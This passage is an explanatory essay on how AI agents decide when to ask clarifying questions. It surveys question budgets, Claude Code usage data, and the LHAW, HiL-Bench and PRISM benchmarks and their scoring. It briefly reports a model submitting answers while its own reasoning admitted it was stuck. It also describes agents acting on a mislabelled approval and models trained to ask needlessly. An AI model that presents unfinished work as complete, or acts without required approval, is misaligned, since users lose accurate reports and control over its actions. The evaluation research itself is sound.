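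The budget also means that asking a question early can prevent the agent from asking a more valuable one later. Suppose an agent has one question left. Asking it now would save the user $15 after subtracting the disruption, but there is a 30% chance that the agent will later need to ask something worth $80. Saving the question is therefore worth 0.3 × $80 = $24 on average, which is more than $15, so the agent should keep quiet now. Without the budget, it could ask both. To make this choice, the agent has to predict a problem it hasn't met yet, which is hardest in unfamiliar work, where questions matter most.

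A question limit that suits a short task may be far too low for a long one. The customer-service agents each handled a single request from a customer who replied immediately. An agent that works for eight hours may have hundreds of decisions to make, and a limit of three questions could force it to guess on most of them. Zhang and colleagues tried limits of one to eight questions on a set of research tasks where the user could supply between 2 and 20 clues. The limits reduced attention cost by 16% but lowered the score by 3.1 points, more than the saving was worth at three points per unit of attention cost. A limit can also be too high. On shopping tasks, where unrestricted agents averaged 1.3 questions, telling agents they could ask three raised their attention cost by 10%, perhaps because they treated the limit as a target.

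Misclassified approvals are a more serious risk. The model that separated required requests from optional ones agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. If it labels a required approval as optional after the budget has run out, the user never sees the request, and the agent is told to carry on. Developers should enforce approvals in the tool that carries out the action, so that a payment can't go through without approval, even if the agent's message was mislabeled.

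An agent that has used up its budget of questions can save the remaining ones for the next checkpoint and work on something else instead of guessing. It could still interrupt at once if the expected loss from a mistake were above a limit the user had set. Suppose the limit is $50 and the agent has used all three of its questions. It would choose the report's font itself, but it would still ask before overwriting records that might cost $2,000 to restore, because even a 5% chance of a mistake makes the expected loss $100.

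## How well current agents judge when to ask

An agent that can ask only three questions has to recognize which ones matter. Developers can look for that ability in records of real use, which show when agents stop and when people step in. They can also remove a fact from a task and see whether the agent asks for it.

### When Claude Code stops, and when its users stop it

For its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude rate the complexity of the user's goal in 500,000 sessions, then compared how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often the user interrupted it. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as complexity rose, but the increase was smaller, and the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

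Claude also sorted the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. These were among the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
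| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A timely question from the agent might have prevented some of the interruptions in which users supplied context or a correction. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, so if 32% of their interruptions are also of this kind, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. That figure includes corrections of plain mistakes, which no question would have prevented, but excludes wrong guesses that nobody noticed.

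Beginners interrupt the agent less often, probably because more of them approve each action and can refuse a bad one before it runs. Anthropic adds that experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

### What a company can learn from its own product

Anthropic can observe people doing real work, where an agent's wrong guess has consequences for them, on a scale that no laboratory could match. But counting an agent's questions isn't enough to tell whether they were the right ones. Two agents that each ask ten questions in a hundred turns have the same question rate, even if one asks about the ten decisions most likely to go wrong and the other asks about file names.

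Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it acts, may also affect how often it stops. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they could check Claude's classifications only against internal data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent knows when to stop.

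Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that people had stopped paying attention. The higher success rate is some evidence against that, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded.

These figures end in early 2026. Anthropic later studied whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

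### Removing a fact from the instructions

In a test, unlike in real use, the researchers know which fact is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete tasks, including the ones in the experiment that gave agents an answer at fixed points. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They made the tasks as follows:

1. A language model divides a complete set of instructions into separate facts, such as where a file is or what format a report should have.
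2. It rates how badly the task needs each fact and how easily an agent could guess it, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A fact's priority is need × (1 − guessability).
3. The software removes one or two facts, favoring those with high priority.
4. Agents attempt the incomplete task several times, which shows whether they always fail, sometimes succeed or manage perfectly well without the fact.

Pu and colleagues discarded versions that had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

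Another model played the user. It answered questions about the missing facts and told the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. These are the results on the short MCP-Atlas tasks, as the percentage of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 |
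| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 |

All five models scored much higher when they could ask questions, but none got back to its original score. To penalize needless questions, Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07.

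This measure makes an agent that rarely asks look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest figure, 0.24, on simulated office work, where it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. The ranking of models also changed with the type of task. On software repairs, GPT-5.2, which had seemed to waste questions on short tasks, was the only model that asked enough. It asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while no other model gained more than four points.

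### Telling the agent that its user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when its user has less time. They added a sentence about the user to Sonnet's instructions on MCP-Atlas and measured the average share of each task it completed. Without questions, Sonnet completed an average of 39.3%.

| What the agent read about its user | Questions in 300 runs | Share completed |
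|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 64.9% |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Very busy, and not to be disturbed except to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |

Sonnet asked the busy user about half as many questions as the available one and kept about 70% of the gain from asking. The questions it dropped were therefore less than half as useful, on average, as those it kept. Sonnet also asked more when the missing fact mattered more. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the fact was critical and the user was available, and 0.22 when the fact hardly mattered and the user was busy.

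This is encouraging, but Sonnet didn't have to work out that the user was busy or decide what that implied, because both were in the sentence. Interrupting the busy user also didn't lower the score. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign a value to the user's time and leave that to later work.

### Three hundred sessions without a script

Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. Each model worked through 100 sessions of office tasks from LHAW that lacked necessary information, which a simulated user supplied on request. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, never more than once per session, and its question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash did not ask in any session.

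They conclude that the models ask about goals too late, because the best time to ask in their other experiment was 10% of the way through a task. But that result came mainly from MCP-Atlas, not from office tasks like these, so there is little evidence that asking earlier would have helped here. They also say that GPT-5.2 asks too often. This is odd, because every task had something missing and GPT-5.2 asked in only half of them, although agents could sometimes complete a task without the missing fact.

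Sonnet completed the task in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Gulati and colleagues tentatively suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number. But they also report that GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter, while Sonnet asked broader ones about the format. The difference of eight sessions across seven tasks could easily be due to general skill or chance.

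A model's rate of asking also depends heavily on the setup. When Pu and colleagues ran office tasks from the same source, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models ranked in the same order, but a developer shouldn't expect these rates to carry over to another product.

### Gaps that appear once the work has begun

An agent can spot some missing facts by reading its instructions, but it discovers others only when it opens a file or inspects a database. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), another test from Scale AI, contains 300 tasks built around such gaps. Half are software repairs, and half require a database query. Human annotators put three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. One query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names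 schools in the south.

The researchers checked that agents had to explore to find these gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

A language model plays the human here too. It gives the answer if the agent's question concerns a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues then score the agent's questions:

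precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a task has five blockers and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 60%. If the agent instead asks 50 questions and resolves four of the five blockers, its recall rises to 80% but its precision falls to 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

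The formula implicitly weighs needless questions against missed ones. An agent with a score of 60% can expect to raise it by asking another question if that question is more than 30% likely to resolve a new blocker. This threshold is the same whether the blocker concerns a chart label or the deletion of a database, and regardless of how disruptive the question would be to the user.

These were the scores in April 2026, in percent. An agent completed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

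| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: must ask | Ask-F1 | Software: all facts given | Software: must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |

Completion fell so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to complete a task. An agent that resolved each of four blockers 80% of the time, independently, would resolve all four in only 41% of attempts. Ask-F1 is therefore a better measure of how well these models asked, but their scores on it were still poor.

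The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Gemini noticed more on the database tasks but asked vague questions. In 45% of the failures that an AI judge classed as alignment failures, Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A developer might be able to fix that fault without retraining the model, by having software look for such admissions and send the agent back to ask.

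### A steep rise since the spring

In early June 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranked models by the share of all 300 tasks they completed when they had to ask, and Claude Opus 4.7 led with 27.67%. By late October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. If the ranking still used the same measure, the best score had nearly tripled in under five months. The April results are therefore weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

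The new scores may overstate the improvement in everyday work. Scale published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar ones. The share of tasks completed also includes no penalty for needless questions, so a model that asked about everything could score 80% and still exhaust its user. Only a high Ask-F1 would show that the newer models have learned when not to ask.

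### Charging for questions during training

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but it doesn't report how large the effect is. Trinh and colleagues, who give more detail, trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and shifts toward behavior that earns more reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question about an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned the share of blockers it had found, such as 0.75 for three out of four.

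Before counting the final reward, asking a question raises the model's expected reward if the question is more than 25% likely to identify a blocker. In a task with four blockers, each one found also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. The model therefore learns to ask even when a question will probably be irrelevant. A developer whose users are surgeons would want a larger penalty.

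*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised a model's Ask-F1 score by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also completed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on task completion. Training on only one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other.

The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. But every task in the benchmark had at least three blockers, so the model may partly have learned to assume that something is always missing. A test on complete tasks, where the right number of questions is zero, would help separate the two explanations. They also evaluated the model on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

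### A gate for offers of help

A developer can also have the agent estimate probabilities, then use a formula to decide whether to interrupt. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for offers of help, such as offering to help a programmer whose tests keep failing. An offer interrupts the person just as a question about the agent's own task does.

PRISM estimates the chance that the person needs help and the chance that they would accept an offer. It speaks up if:

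chance of acceptance ≥ cost of an unwanted offer ÷ (cost of an unwanted offer + chance of need × cost of missed help)

Suppose an unwanted offer costs $5 and missed help costs $10. If the person is 80% likely to need help, the agent should offer it when the chance of acceptance is at least $5 ÷ ($5 + 80% of $10), or 38%. If they are 20% likely to need it, the threshold rises to 71%. When an estimate falls close to the threshold, PRISM reasons longer before deciding. This happened in about 11% of cases, so it added little delay overall.

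Fu and colleagues trained a small model on 1,800 examples labeled by a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on 233 recorded episodes of coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of its offers of help were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier agent built for the same test and 28% for DeepSeek-R1. The small model still offered help 99% of the time when it was welcome.

Three AI judges decided which offers were welcome, and one of them was DeepSeek-R1, which also supplied PRISM's training examples. Human experts gave similar results, rating 26% of PRISM's offers and 30% of DeepSeek-R1's as unwanted, so PRISM's improvement over DeepSeek-R1 seems real but modest.

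The gate also needs accurate probabilities. Before training, the same small model did worse with PRISM's formula than with a fixed threshold of 50%. It missed more chances to help, and a larger share of its offers were unwanted. A developer who can't check an agent's probabilities may be better off with a fixed threshold.

PRISM assigns penalties to missed chances to help and to unwanted offers, and keeps them fixed throughout an interaction. Fu and colleagues point out that a missed chance does more harm near a deadline, and that an unwanted offer does less harm when someone is visibly stuck. They also warn that a gate like PRISM's needs firm rules to keep it from suppressing critical security warnings.

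### Users who are always free

The simulated users in LHAW, HiL-Bench and the 300 sessions know the answer, reply at once, and respond to the tenth question as well as the first. They make training easy to repeat, and a developer can run thousands of sessions overnight without bothering anyone. But an agent that practices only with them never has a question go unanswered, so it never has to choose between waiting and guessing.

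Slow or missing replies would change what the agent should learn. If the user answered only half of the agent's questions, and an unanswered question carried the same penalty as an irrelevant one, the 25% threshold in HiL-Bench would double to 50%. An agent that had learned the lower threshold would ask too often.

The simulated users also give unusually clear feedback. Trinh and colleagues required every blocker to have a single correct answer, whereas a real user may say "whatever you think is best" or give an answer and change it an hour later. Real users also don't usually say that a question is irrelevant, and may instead answer it politely and turn off notifications the next day.

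Developers could make simulated users less patient by having them reply late, ignore some messages, or penalize each further question more heavily. They would need to base those delays and penalties on data from real people, or the agent would still be learning to suit an invented user.

### What these tests leave out

None of the four tests described here combines risk, urgency, availability and the choice of channel:

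| Test | Risk | Urgency | Availability | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW | Whether the task fails | No deadline | A sentence in the instructions, in one experiment | One question tool |
| 300 sessions | Whether the task fails | No deadline, but records when the agent asks | Always free | One question tool |
| HiL-Bench | Every blocker makes the task fail | No deadline | Always free | One question tool |
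| PRISM's test | Fixed costs for unwanted and missed offers | Costs don't change over time | The person's recent activity | Make an offer or stay silent |

LHAW comes closest, because Sonnet had to consider both how much a fact mattered and how busy its user was. But a failed task in LHAW does no harm beyond the failure itself, so picking the wrong file format counts against an agent as much as deleting a customer database.

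In LHAW, HiL-Bench and the 300 sessions, the agents also lacked information, not permission. A good score on these tests doesn't show that an agent would ask for permission before making a payment it was sure its user wanted.

A broader test could use situations like the fare that expires during a meeting. The agent would know the deadline and see the user's calendar, and could book, wait, send a message or call. Researchers would then add up the dollar cost of its mistakes, delays and interruptions. They would have to invent the dollar amounts, but they could vary them and check that the agent's behavior changes in the right direction. For instance, it should stop calling when they set the cost of a call very high.
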